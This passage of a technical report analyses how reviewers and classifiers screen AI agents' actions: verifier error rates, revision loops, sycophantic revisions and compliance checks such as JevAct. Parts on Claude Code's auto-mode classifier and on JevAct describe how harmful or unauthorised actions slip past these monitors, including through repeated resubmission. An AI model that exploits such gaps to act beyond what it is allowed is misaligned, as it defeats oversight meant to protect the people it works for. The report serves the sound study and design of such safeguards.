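The reason is much the same as with the returned proposals. Stroebl and colleagues describe it with a simple model, using values they observed for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model. About 58% of tasks are easy, and Llama gets 87% of these right. The other 42% are hard, and it gets 13% of these right. The tests pass every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, a single rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%. Of the programs that pass on the first attempt, 16% are wrong. That share rises to 42% on the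 second attempt and 58% on the third.

Later work has made the limit exact. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives a formula for a system that makes k attempts at a task and chooses at random among those the verifier accepts, which has the same success rate as stopping at the first acceptance. Let p be the chance that a fresh attempt is good. The verifier accepts an attempt with probability s = pg + (1 − p)b, and the chance of ending with a good result is

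(pg / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ).

As k grows, the second factor approaches 1, which leaves a ceiling of pg / s. If only 10% of attempts at a hard task are good, and g and b are 95% and 10% as before, the ceiling is 51%, so unlimited attempts would still produce a bad result nearly half the time.

Iyengar also found that b depends on the proposer. Across 17 models, the share of incorrect programs that the tests accepted ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and it rose closely with the model's ability. This fits with the earlier result, because stronger models make far fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch. Suppose a company switches to a better agent, and the number of bad proposals per 1,000 falls from 50 to 10. One bad action would get through if b stayed at 10%, but about three would if b rose to 31%. Iyengar could remove the effect for verifiers that give a score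 by resetting the pass mark for each model, but pass-or-fail tests have no mark to reset.

How strict a check should be depends on how many attempts the agent gets. Iyengar examined a coding agent that tried to fix 492 real software issues while a language model checked its fixes. When the agent had one attempt per issue, a check with a middling pass mark reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it discarded correct fixes and the agent couldn't try again. Iyengar's planning method selected no check for one attempt, a lenient check for two, and a stricter one for four or more. But Iyengar's scoring treats a missing fix and a wrong fix as equally bad. For payments, where a wrong action is much worse than none, a check can be worthwhile even for a single attempt.

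A few attempts are often enough. Sarkar and Baichoo (2026), in *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, studied systems that generate several answers and keep the highest-scoring one. Across 185 sets of scored answers, the median system was within about 3 percentage points of its best accuracy by the tenth answer.

### When mistakes go together

Reviewers often make mistakes on the same cases, because some bad proposals look fine to everyone. If ρ is the correlation between two reviewers' verdicts on bad proposals, the chance that both approve one is b² + ρb(1 − b). The same formula, with g in place of b, works for good proposals. When both must approve, the example changes as follows:

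| Correlation | Bad actions approved | Good actions blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (independent) | 0.5 | 92.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 70.1 |
| 1 (always the same verdict) | 5 | 47.5 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second review stops half as many of the remaining bad actions as it would if the reviewers were independent, and it also blocks fewer good ones. With perfect correlation, it adds time without changing any outcomes.

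In a loop, fewer errors accumulate when they are correlated across rounds. If the evaluator approves the same 10% of bad proposals in every round, resubmitting the proposals unchanged leaves the total at 5 instead of raising it to 20. Real evaluators probably misjudge some proposals every time and vary from round to round on others.

Iyengar derives a test for whether extra reviews lower quality under majority voting, but it applies to any way of combining reviews. The share of approved actions that are bad rises if the combination multiplies false approvals by a larger factor than correct approvals. Letting either of two independent reviewers approve an action raises this share, because it multiplies false approvals by 1.9 and correct approvals by only 1.05.

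The proposer's attempts can be correlated too. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved a set of 128 mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten attempts would have produced at least one right answer for 96% of them. The real figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

### Anthropic's two-stage classifier

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier model approves or blocks actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports how errors changed between the classifier's two stages. Stage 1 gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, stage 2 reviews the same material and reasons before deciding.

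The system blocks an action only if both stages flag it. The stages run one after the other, but either can approve, so this is parallel review. Sah and Stiglitz made the same point about a hierarchy that rejects a project only when both bureaus veto it, which works exactly like a polyarchy. The theory predicts fewer false rejections and more false approvals, and that is what Anthropic measured:

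| Test set | Error | Stage 1 alone | Both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | Harmful action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Harmful action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

These figures imply that stage 2 releases about 95% of the harmless actions that stage 1 flags, but also about 11% of the real harmful ones. The two stages are unlikely to be independent, since they use the same model and the same input apart from the final instruction. The 17% is also imprecise because it rests on 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

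Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful (an invented figure), stage 2 would prevent about 800 false blocks but let through one more harmful action. Each false block is a fairly minor setback, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task.

Claude Code stops and asks a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, which limits how often an agent can revise an action and try again. A harmful action has a 17% chance of getting past the classifier on one try. With up to three tries at the same action, that chance would rise to 43% if the verdicts were independent, but stay at 17% if they were always identical. The real figure is probably nearer 17%, since the classifier would see almost the same thing each time.

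Error rates also depend heavily on the test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 81% of the actions that went beyond the user's authorisation, while the classifier allowed 70.3% of those it reviewed. The overall rate was higher because auto mode approves some kinds of action, such as editing files inside the project, without consulting the classifier, which has the same effect as adding a parallel reviewer that always approves them.

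Anthropic has since changed the classifier, and its announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Of 1,053 dangerous commands covered in the same announcement, people missed 910 and the classifier missed 116. From the published counts, both missed the same 110 commands, compared with about 100 if their mistakes had been independent.

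The mistakes were therefore close to independent, but requiring both approvals would have stopped only 6 more commands than the classifier alone. Letting either one approve would have allowed 916 of the 1,053.

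## How revision loops repair or damage a proposal

In practice, an agent that receives a comment may fix the fault, replace it with a different one, break something that worked or resubmit the same proposal. The arithmetic in favour of revision used a simpler model, in which feedback fixes half of the returned bad proposals each time and never spoils a good one.

### The loop, step by step

A revision loop follows five steps:

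1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The evaluator gives a verdict and, if the verdict is revise, writes feedback.
3. On approve, veto or escalate, the loop ends.
4. On revise, if the agent has revisions left, it submits a new version and the process returns to step 2.
5. If the agent has no revisions left, a fallback rule decides what happens.

The feedback in step 2 needs an evaluator that can write. In *Jev-LiteMAS*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) used a "decision model", which can only choose among fixed options, to screen the work of a team of AI agents. It could pass or flag a piece of work, but a flag alone gives an agent no information about how to repair it. Flagged work therefore went to a language model, which either accepted it or wrote a correction. On maths problems with planted errors, this arrangement reached 94.0% accuracy, compared with 94.7% when a language model did all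 the checking. It used 15% fewer language-model tokens (the units of text a model processes) than full language-model checking.

The pseudocode has a separate step for when the budget runs out, but whoever configures the system decides what that step does. That decision deserves more attention than it usually gets.

### When the revision budget runs out

The software can execute the latest version, abandon the action or ask a person. The earlier example of 1,000 proposals shows how much depends on this, if the evaluator keeps its original strictness and each revision again fixes half of the returned bad ones. With a revision budget of two, about 24 proposals reach their second revision. From there the results diverge:

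| Rule after the second revision | Bad actions executed | Good actions executed | Cases left for a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Execute without another review | 17.4 | 982.6 | 0 |
| Review once more, then abandon | 8.3 | 981.9 | 0 |
| Review once more, then ask a person | 8.3, plus the person's false approvals | 981.9, plus any good ones the person approves | 9.8 |

Executing without another review doubles the number of bad actions and saves less than one good action. It is still a common rule in research systems. The checker in *Think Before You Act* (2026) allows one or two revisions, depending on the type of action, and then lets the next proposal through unchecked so that it can't block the agent forever. In *Prefix Executability* (2026), an agent that has had five plans rejected continues without an accepted plan.

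A variant is to go back to the first version, as the navigation agent in *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation* (2026) does if none of its candidate moves gets support. Revision hasn't damaged that version, but the review didn't support it either. The rule makes some sense for an agent that has to move somewhere, but very little for one about to send £48,000.

Abandoning the action is safer when doing nothing is harmless. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) describes an agent that must collect enough evidence before it may give a verdict. If its budget runs out first, it returns no verdict, which counts as a wrong answer. Outside a benchmark, the harm from abandoning an action depends on what the agent has already done. An agent that cancels an old order and then abandons the replacement leaves the company worse off than before.

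A human reviewer can raise objections that a loop between an agent and an automatic checker would miss. *AllPath* (2026) reports on a deployed trading agent that proposed changes to its own strategies. For 17 days in August, every proposal waited for the human operator's decision. The operator approved one that corrected thresholds written in the wrong units. After a price rise, the agent proposed buying closer to the market price. The proposal was coherently argued and broke no rule, but the operator vetoed it because of a view of the market that the agent didn't hold. More rounds with an automatic checker would probably not have produced that objection.

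Asking a person takes time, and the person needs to know that the proposal has already failed several reviews. In the example above, about 93% of the proposals that get this far are bad.

### Repairs minus damage

On questions with known answers, a simple identity gives the effect of a revision loop:

final accuracy = starting accuracy + repairs − damage.

A repair turns a wrong answer into a right one, and damage turns a right answer into a wrong one. When both are measured as a share of all questions, the change in accuracy equals repair minus damage by definition. Accuracy stays the same when one wrong answer replaces another, or when an answer is rejected but not changed.

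In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, Tanveer (2026) counted how often revision repaired or damaged solutions to 100 olympiad maths problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, solved each problem once. Three reviewers judged the same 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers. After a rejection, the solver received the criticism and revised once, with no further review.

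| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Repairs | Damage | Final accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| The solver itself | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 9 | 3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another model family | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 0 | 0 | 52% |

Self-review caught the most errors, but it also rejected 35% of the solver's right answers, and its gain of 6 points was not statistically significant. The reviewer from another model family produced a statistically significant gain of 12 points. That may be an underestimate, because a usage limit cut off 16% of that model's reviews and Tanveer counted those as approvals. The experiment was too small to establish that this reviewer beat self-review on final accuracy.

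The weakest reviewer changed no answers and doubled the number of tokens. In one case it praised the reasoning behind an answer of 6 when the right answer was 133. All the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so it might have performed differently under other conditions.

Self-review damaged only three answers, mostly because the solver ignored it. The reviewer rejected 18 right answers, and the solver returned 15 of them unchanged. It changed the other three, and all three became wrong. In one, the reviewer cited an irrelevant theorem to object to a correct count of 17 circles, and the solver changed its answer to 7. If the solver had changed all 18 right answers to wrong ones, final accuracy would have been 52 + 9 − 18 = 43%, well below its accuracy with no review.

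A company that looks only at final results could therefore keep a bad reviewer for months without noticing. The damage would appear when the company switched to an agent that followed comments more faithfully. To find out earlier, it would have to record how often the reviewer rejects sound proposals, including those the agent resubmits unchanged.

### Changed answers that are still wrong

Researchers have argued about self-review since 2023. In *Self-Refine*, published that year, Madaan and colleagues had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, and they reported better results. Later in 2023, Huang and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* that without outside feedback, self-correction did not improve reasoning and often made it worse. They also pointed out that some of the earlier gains came from experiments that used the right answers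 to decide when to stop revising, which kept the model from changing answers that were already right.

*Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) tested newer models on maths and science questions. In some experiments a model reviewed its own answer, and in others three copies of a model debated for five rounds. Across 14 combinations of model, question set and method, between 53% and 94% of changed answers were wrong after the change.

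The two studies measure different things, so this result is not necessarily worse than Tanveer's. Tanveer sorts the outcomes of every rejection into repairs, damage, changes from one wrong answer to another, and no change. Nilayam and colleagues look at every changed answer and check only whether the new one is wrong. They therefore count a change from one wrong answer to another as a failure, although it doesn't affect accuracy.

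By their measure, 26 of the 35 changes (74%) after self-review in Tanveer's experiment were failures. So were 12 of the 24 changes after review by the other model family, even though that review did no damage and raised accuracy by 12 points. Nilayam and colleagues report a similar case, in which copies of GPT-4.1 debated maths competition problems and 84% of changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. They suggest that majority voting among the copies contributed to the gain.

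A high failure rate among changed answers therefore shows that most revisions are wasted effort, but not that they do harm. Whether they do depends on how many of the answers were right beforehand, and the paper's figures on this conflict. It reports that under 2% of all changes were to right answers. But when GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to graduate-level science questions, about 43 of its 126 changes produced a right answer, and accuracy still fell by 2 points. Accuracy falls only when damage exceeds repairs, which is impossible if only two or three changes affected right answers. Unreadable answers, which the paper leaves out of its count of changes, might explain part of the discrepancy.

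### Whether the proposer uses the feedback

A reviewer's good judgement achieves nothing if the proposer ignores it. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Precise but Uncoupled*, using 4,181 problems from Omni-MATH, the collection of competition problems that Tanveer also used. They organised copies of one model in two ways. In a pipeline, a planner broke up the problem, an executor wrote an answer, and a reviewer approved it or sent back advice. In a group discussion, three peers worked on a shared answer and all had to approve it.

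| Measure | Pipeline | Group discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful criticisms that changed the next answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Right answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved on first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline had a more precise reviewer than the group discussion but got worse results. Its executor often kept its old answer after a correct warning. Keeping old answers also protected it from false alarms, so making the proposer more responsive will tend to increase both repairs and damage. The group discussion got better results because, on hard problems, there were many wrong answers to repair.

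For actions, the relevant figures are those for first submissions. Both systems could try again after learning that their answer was wrong, but an agent that has just paid the wrong account can't.

The two designs differ in more than their use of criticism, and the discussion used about 54% more tokens, so Yang and colleagues also varied the pipeline alone. When they required the executor to acknowledge each criticism, the share of useful criticisms that changed the answer fell from 33.6% to 17.5%, and final accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The executor could follow the new instruction by acknowledging a criticism without changing its answer.

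Placing the criticism directly in the executor's working text did slightly better, with final accuracy of 86.3%. However, only 22.7% of useful criticisms changed the answer, a smaller share than in the original pipeline, so greater use of feedback can't explain the gain.

A manager therefore learns little if the accounts agent replies, "I have taken your comment into account". The manager could compare the two versions of the proposal to see whether the agent has attached a note of the phone call.

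### Giving in to mistaken feedback

An agent can also defer too much to feedback, rewriting correct work because a user or reviewer wrote "that's wrong, redo it." Simply telling the agent to stand by its work makes it reject valid corrections too.

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested a remedy borrowed from advice on human decision-making. Before reading the feedback, the agent writes down its main claims, the checks that support each one and its confidence in it. The record then guides its response:

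| Recorded confidence | Vague complaint | Specific complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% or more | Keep the work and ask what failed | Check the reported fault and revise only if it is real |
| Below 50% | Ask a question before editing | Fix the part in question |

One experiment gave each of five Gemini models criticism of 20 finished reports and calculations. The criticism was mistaken for the 15 sound ones and valid for the five flawed ones.

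| Method | Sound work spoiled | Flawed work fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No record | 41 of 75 (54.7%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| Record written after reading the feedback | 34 of 75 (45.3%) | 24 of 25 (96%) |
| Record written before reading the feedback | 9 of 75 (12.0%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The timing made most of the difference. Bui argues that an agent that has already read a complaint writes a weaker record that agrees with it. A related test on software patches supports this. After a complaint that named no fault, the models' confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement, so they were reacting to the objection itself rather than to the code.

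Gemini 4.0 Argon, the strongest of the five models, spoiled none of the 15 sound reports when it had no record and one when it did. On software patches, though, it still reversed about one in ten correct judgements without a record, so greater ability had not eliminated such reversals.

Recording confidence early can also make an agent keep a wrong first answer. In a financial test, smaller models often began with a wrong calculation, and keeping it after a helpful hint lowered their accuracy. While coding was still in progress, writing a record only when the agent's confidence was low worked better. All the users in these experiments were simulated, and most mistaken complaints were short. A real manager's comment may mix a valid point with a mistaken one.

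An agent that defends its proposed action must still wait for approval. If the manager returns the invoice with "this looks wrong", the accounts agent should resubmit the same payment with the call note and ask what the problem is. It shouldn't drop a sound payment because of a vague remark, or send the money without approval because it feels confident.

### When another round stops paying

The simplest stop rule is to end the loop at the first approval. In *Feedback Over Form* (2026), small coding models with 1 to 3 billion parameters revised programs after seeing the results of running them. Four set-ups each had to complete three rounds of revision, even on programs that already worked. In 11 of these 12 rounds the models broke more programs than they fixed, and in the other they broke as many as they fixed. Stopping the loop as soon as a program succeeded preserved the repairs and removed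 most opportunities for damage, and the number of solved problems then rose with further rounds.

A revision loop needs a reliable way to tell whether a revision has succeeded. If the verifier makes mistakes, the loop may stop on a bad version or keep rewriting a good one. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) treats the verifier's false approvals and false rejections separately. If the evidence doesn't show whether another repair would help or hurt, its method falls back on the best version so far. When that version is a proposed action, it should still need approval before it runs.

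Further rounds also bring smaller gains. In *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (2026), image-analysis agents succeeded on about 62% of tasks after one attempt, 70% after two, 75% after three and 79% after five. After the third attempt, they mostly repeated earlier plans with small changes in wording. It is therefore reasonable to stop when a plan repeats, as the navigation agent described earlier does.

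Wang and colleagues found a similar curve when they limited the number of language-model calls per task. On a test of combining research ideas across disciplines, accuracy was 46.7% with two calls, 70.0% with four and 73.3% with six. The limit counts all the agents' calls, including those for revisions, so accuracy with two calls may have been low because tasks were cut short.

Each round takes about as many resources as the last, so a fixed number of rounds will be too many for some proposals and too few for others. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the best stopping policy uses the same threshold in every round. In experiments with three models, this policy consistently did better than a fixed number of rounds.

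The right revision budget may also depend on the proposer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models and found that GPT-3.5, the weaker one, kept correcting its errors through three rounds and reached 68%, while DeepSeek stopped improving after the first, at 20%. Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often set up the problem wrongly. The paper's hypothesis is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. This fits Iyengar's finding that stronger models' mistakes are harder to catch, though three models are weak evidence for a general rule. If the hypothesis is right, a better agent needs fewer revisions overall, but its remaining errors need a more specific comment than "check your work".

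### Checking early or at the end

Many proposals are built in several steps, and an early mistake gets harder to find as later work builds on it. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) studied a chain of four AI agents that wrote financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the text, and the fourth checked it for consistency without seeing the filings. They planted 346 false figures after the first step. With a check at every handoff, 16.2% of these reached the final report, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end and 60.7% with no check.

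That comparison exaggerates the benefit of checking early. The check at the end could detect a false figure but not correct it, because no agent came after it. A revision loop would send the report back. The checks also compared figures with known reference values, which a reviewer often lacks.

In a separate test, which gives fairer evidence on timing, GPT-4o looked for suspicious figures after each step without being given the correct values. It flagged 72.0% of the false figures right after the first step but only 50.9% in the final text. By then, a false cost of $71.2 billion might have become an 8.3% increase in a paragraph about supply chains.

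Checking at every handoff also added little to the first check, which caught 75.4% of the false figures. All three checks together caught 76.9%. In about a third of the caught cases, the next agent removed the false figure but failed to put in the right one, which is another example of a proposer acting on only part of the feedback.

An extra check on the invoice is best placed when the agent first reads the new bank details, before it uses them to prepare and justify a payment. The review before payment is still necessary because new mistakes can enter later.

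### From answers to actions

Most of this evidence comes from questions with one right answer, and actions differ from such questions in three ways that matter. First, all wrong answers to a maths problem are equally wrong, but some bad actions do more harm than others. A revision that turns a late payment into a payment to a thief replaces one bad action with a far more harmful one. For actions, the identity therefore needs to weight each change by its consequences.

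Agents' proposals may also be good far more often than the answers in Tanveer's experiment, 52% of which were right. That would leave less to repair and more to damage. Self-review there repaired 9 of the 48 wrong answers and damaged 3 of the 52 right ones. At those rates, it would lower accuracy whenever more than about 76% of the original answers were right, and if 95% were right, accuracy would fall to about 90%. The rates would surely change on easier tasks, and the damage rate rests on three cases, but review that raises a struggling agent's accuracy can clearly lower a reliable agent's.

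The third difference favours review. A maths problem contains everything needed to solve it, so a reviewer can add only better reasoning, whereas a reviewer of actions can also ask the agent to find a missing fact, such as whether the supplier really changed banks.

Direct tests on actions are fewer, and their results vary by task. In *Reinforced Agent*, Ta, Zhu and Shayandeh (2026) had GPT-4o review a customer-service agent's actions before they ran, with up to five rounds. The agent also used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The average success rate across three kinds of simulated service rose from 48.7% to 55.8%. All the gain came from telecoms, where success rose from 41.2% to 64.0%. Success fell slightly for airlines (42.0% to 40.7%) and retail (62.9% to 62.6%).

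Ta and colleagues also report that, in a simpler test of single actions, the best reviewer corrected 36.8% of errors and made 11.7% of correct responses wrong. These rates can't describe the whole test, because losing 11.7% of all correct responses would have limited final accuracy to 88.3%, and the reported accuracy is about 91%.

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) used a better design for finding out which actions deserve review. Each time a customer-service agent proposed an action, the software randomly either executed it directly or sent it to a stronger model, GPT-6 Luna. The reviewer could approve the action, replace it or ask the customer for more information, so the experiment measures the effect of letting the reviewer amend actions as well as the value of its feedback. Because of the randomization, differences in the final outcome between reviewed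 and unreviewed actions reflect the review itself.

For an agent based on the small model GPT-5 nano, review improved the success rate both for actions that looked up information and for those that changed records. Reviewing order cancellations helped, but it was unclear whether reviewing payment changes did. For Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing look-ups made almost no difference on average, although it helped when the agent retrieved account details.

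Review had similarly uneven effects in a second experiment, in which agents operated a simulated phone. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing actions that involved times and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing the conversion of a date into a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Sawarni and colleagues tested 49 overlapping groups of actions, so a few would stand out by chance even if review had no effect. They recommend confirming such results in a new experiment, with the groups specified in advance.

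## Compliance checks inside the loop

A compliance check tests a proposed action against a stated rule. It doesn't judge whether the action is a good idea, so it covers only part of what a reviewer has to settle. For the £48,000 invoice, there are three separate questions:

- **Rule:** does the payment break the policy? The policy forbids paying a changed account before someone has phoned the supplier.
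- **Facts:** does the record establish what the rule depends on? Somebody must have made the call, and the supplier must have confirmed the account.
- **Wisdom:** should the company pay? If half the goods arrived broken, paying in full may be a mistake even with a perfect call note on file.

The right verdict depends on the answer. A missing call note warrants revision, because someone can still find out whether the call took place, while a denial from the supplier warrants a veto. If the check reports only "failed", the reviewer can't tell which verdict applies.

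### What the check has to see

Checking a spending limit requires only the proposed action, but checking most rules in a customer-service policy requires more information. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) examined the airline policy in τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under written company rules. Of the policy's 43 requirements, 29 depended on the conversation or on what the agent had looked up earlier.

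The accounts agent proposed the same payment before and after the phone call. A check that uses only the amount and the account number must give the same verdict both times, so one of those verdicts is wrong.

Kang and colleagues turn this into a formula. Let A be the proposed action, H everything that happened before it, and p(H, A) the chance that the action complies, given both. Suppose the check states a probability of compliance and the score is its squared error. The best check that sees only A then does worse than the best check that sees H as well, by

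E[Var(p(H, A) | A)],

which is the average variation in p among cases where the proposed action looks the same. If half of all payments to changed accounts follow a confirmed call and half don't, p is 1 in half the cases and 0 in the rest. The extra error is 0.25, which is what a check would score by answering "50%" every time.

Kang and colleagues also hid the conversation from their checking model. In 104 runs where the right outcome required changing a record, the model then blocked every change.

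### From a written policy to a check

JevAct, the October 2026 system in *Think Before You Act*, splits the work between code and a model. Before the agent starts work, a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) reads the policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools. The preparation has five steps for each tool that can change a record:

1. Claude writes yes-or-no questions that each test one fact, such as "Did the user actually request to cancel this reservation?" The airline policy produced 86 questions for six tools.
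2. Claude combines the questions into a Boolean rule, a formula built from "and", "or" and "not". The airline allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds, which a plain list of questions can't express.
3. Claude writes code that reads the agent's earlier look-ups and calculates dates, totals and allowances. The code may report a violation only when the records make it certain.
4. The developers run the code on logged actions, and Claude corrects its bugs, such as reading an error message as a customer record. On airline tasks held back for testing, this cut the code's false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct actions.
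5. The developers drop any question that signals a violation on more than 10% of a tool's logged actions, which removed 17 of the 86. From then on, a dropped question counts as satisfied.

The last step assumes that real violations are rare. If an accounts department skipped the phone call for one payment in five, that step could discard the question that mattered.

For the invoice, the result might look like this:

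| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Questions | Has the company paid this account before? Did someone phone the supplier after the notice of the change? Did the supplier confirm the new account? |
| Boolean rule | paid before OR (phoned AND confirmed) |
| Code | The amount matches the invoice; the number dialled was on file before the change |

When the agent proposes an action that changes a record, the code runs first. Kev-27B, a decision model that can only choose among fixed answers, then answers the questions that depend on the conversation. The software applies the rule to those answers. If the action fails either check, the software discards the proposal and tells the agent what failed. The agent can correct the action, ask the customer for missing information or explain why it can't help. It can also resubmit the action if it judges the action to be right. JevAct never substitutes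 an action of its own, unlike the reviewers that Ali's evidence gate restricted.

After a second objection, the agent is told to answer the customer instead of trying again. But it can ignore this advice, because nothing checks the second revision before it runs. An accounts agent that proposed the same forbidden payment three times would therefore make the payment on the third attempt.

### Conditions that nobody discussed

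JevAct has a second check for telecoms support. It runs when the agent is about to hand the customer to a person or say that nothing more can be done. Kev goes through a list of troubleshooting steps and judges whether each one is settled, meaning that the agent tried it, found it unnecessary or ruled it out.

One step is to enable roaming for customers who are abroad. The obvious question is whether the agent enabled roaming "or the user is not traveling". If nobody mentioned travel, the step looks settled, and the agent could give up on a customer who is abroad with roaming switched off. The instructions to Claude therefore state that a condition nobody discussed is not ruled out. This adds a separate step to the list, asking whether the customer is travelling.

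It is a mistake for a compliance check to treat "unknown" as "no". Suppose the company's policy said "hold the payment if the supplier disputes the change of account". If nobody had asked the supplier, no dispute would be on file and the payment would pass.

JevAct is less strict about actions that change records. For these, an answer counts as "no" only when Kev is almost certain, so a fact that nobody has established can still pass. This keeps false rejections rare but lets many bad actions through. In a replay of 260 airline actions with known labels, Kev's answers flagged 2 of the 159 correct actions and 32 of the 101 incorrect ones.

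Better answers to the compiled questions would not have caught all the remaining errors, because 42 of the 101 incorrect actions broke none of the rules those questions check. The questions cover the airline's policy, but these actions were wrong because they did not match the customer's request. For example, a booking for the wrong day can still comply with the policy.

### Which part earns the gain

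The main experiments compared each agent with and without JevAct, using the same underlying model and three runs of every task. All eight agents improved with JevAct on 114 telecoms tasks. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 16.9 percentage points on average, and from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

On the 50 airline tasks, four of the six agents solved more tasks in all three runs and two solved fewer. The changes ranged from −4 to +10 percentage points, with each task worth 2 points. The developers had switched off the hand-off check for these tasks because, in offline tests, it flagged 26% of the hand-offs in episodes that the agent had otherwise solved. By Kang and colleagues' count, the correct response in 24 of the 50 tasks is to refuse the customer's request.

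The telecoms gain is uncertain. It did not appear when a different model, gpt-oss-120b, played the customer (a change of −1.8 points, 95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4). The developers also used outcomes from 74 of the 114 tasks to decide which troubleshooting steps to drop, and revised the list after reviewing results.

To find out which parts mattered, the paper tested versions of the check on the airline tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per task:

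| Version | Tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| No check | 50.0% |
| Code and questions | 72.0% |
| Code only | 68.0% |
| Questions only | 57.1% |
| Code and questions, one revision instead of two | 68.0% |
| Every record-changing action returned once, right or wrong | 50.0% |

Code earns most of the gain here. Adding the questions to it solved two more tasks, which could easily be chance.

A second attempt alone can help, depending on the agent, although the last row suggests it doesn't. In a further test with three runs per task, returning every action once barely changed the share of tasks GPT-4.1 completed in all three runs (26% to 28%), while the full check raised it to 40%. With gpt-oss-120b, returning every action or returning actions at random raised the share from 32% to 42%, as much as the full check did, so the content of the verdicts added no measurable benefit for that agent.

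No such breakdown exists for telecoms, where the gains were largest. The hand-off check is the most likely cause of those gains. PolicyGuard, which checks only actions that change records, solved just one more of the same 114 tasks in all of its runs, although with a different agent. But the hand-off check wasn't very good at telling necessary fixes from unnecessary ones. In a replay of 609 hand-offs, it named 319 of 533 fixes that the customer still needed, but also 193 of 245 that the customer didn't need. Much of its benefit may come from keeping the agent working longer. An unnecessary step is fine when it means checking a phone setting, but in a payment process it could delay every supplier.

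### Four other designs

PolicyGuard gives a second model the policy, a checklist and the whole conversation before each record-changing action. The model marks each requirement as met or not met, and each blocked action comes with a short message about what is missing.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. In an example close to the invoice case, the software asks the user to confirm before it transfers money to anyone who isn't a family member. The responses resemble the verdicts in this report. The software can stop the action (veto), ask the user (escalate), make the agent reconsider (revise) or run a predefined action instead.

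*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) converts policy documents into logical rules and uses a model with tools to establish the facts. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to judge whether each tool call is safe, which is a different question from whether it follows company policy.

| System | Benefit in its own tests | Cost or limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PolicyGuard | Airline tasks solved in all four runs rose by 6 to 12 points for three agents | 1.7 to 3.8 extra conversation turns on tasks that required a change |
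| AgentSpec | Hazardous robot tasks carried out fell to 0%, from as much as 79% in the worst category | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% |
| ShieldAgent | Identified 90.1% of violated rules | Wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe cases |
| ToolSafe | Harmful tool calls fell by 65% on average | Tests harmful requests and attacks, not company rules |

These figures can't be used to rank the systems because the tasks differ so much. AgentSpec's perfect score on hazards also depended on rules its developers wrote by hand from detailed descriptions of the risks. When OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, wrote the robot rules, they found only 71% of the hazards, although 96% of what they flagged was hazardous. Handwritten rules also produce false alarms. In a test on risky computer code, AgentSpec flagged 333 programs, and its developers, acting as the user, released 58 of them as harmless.

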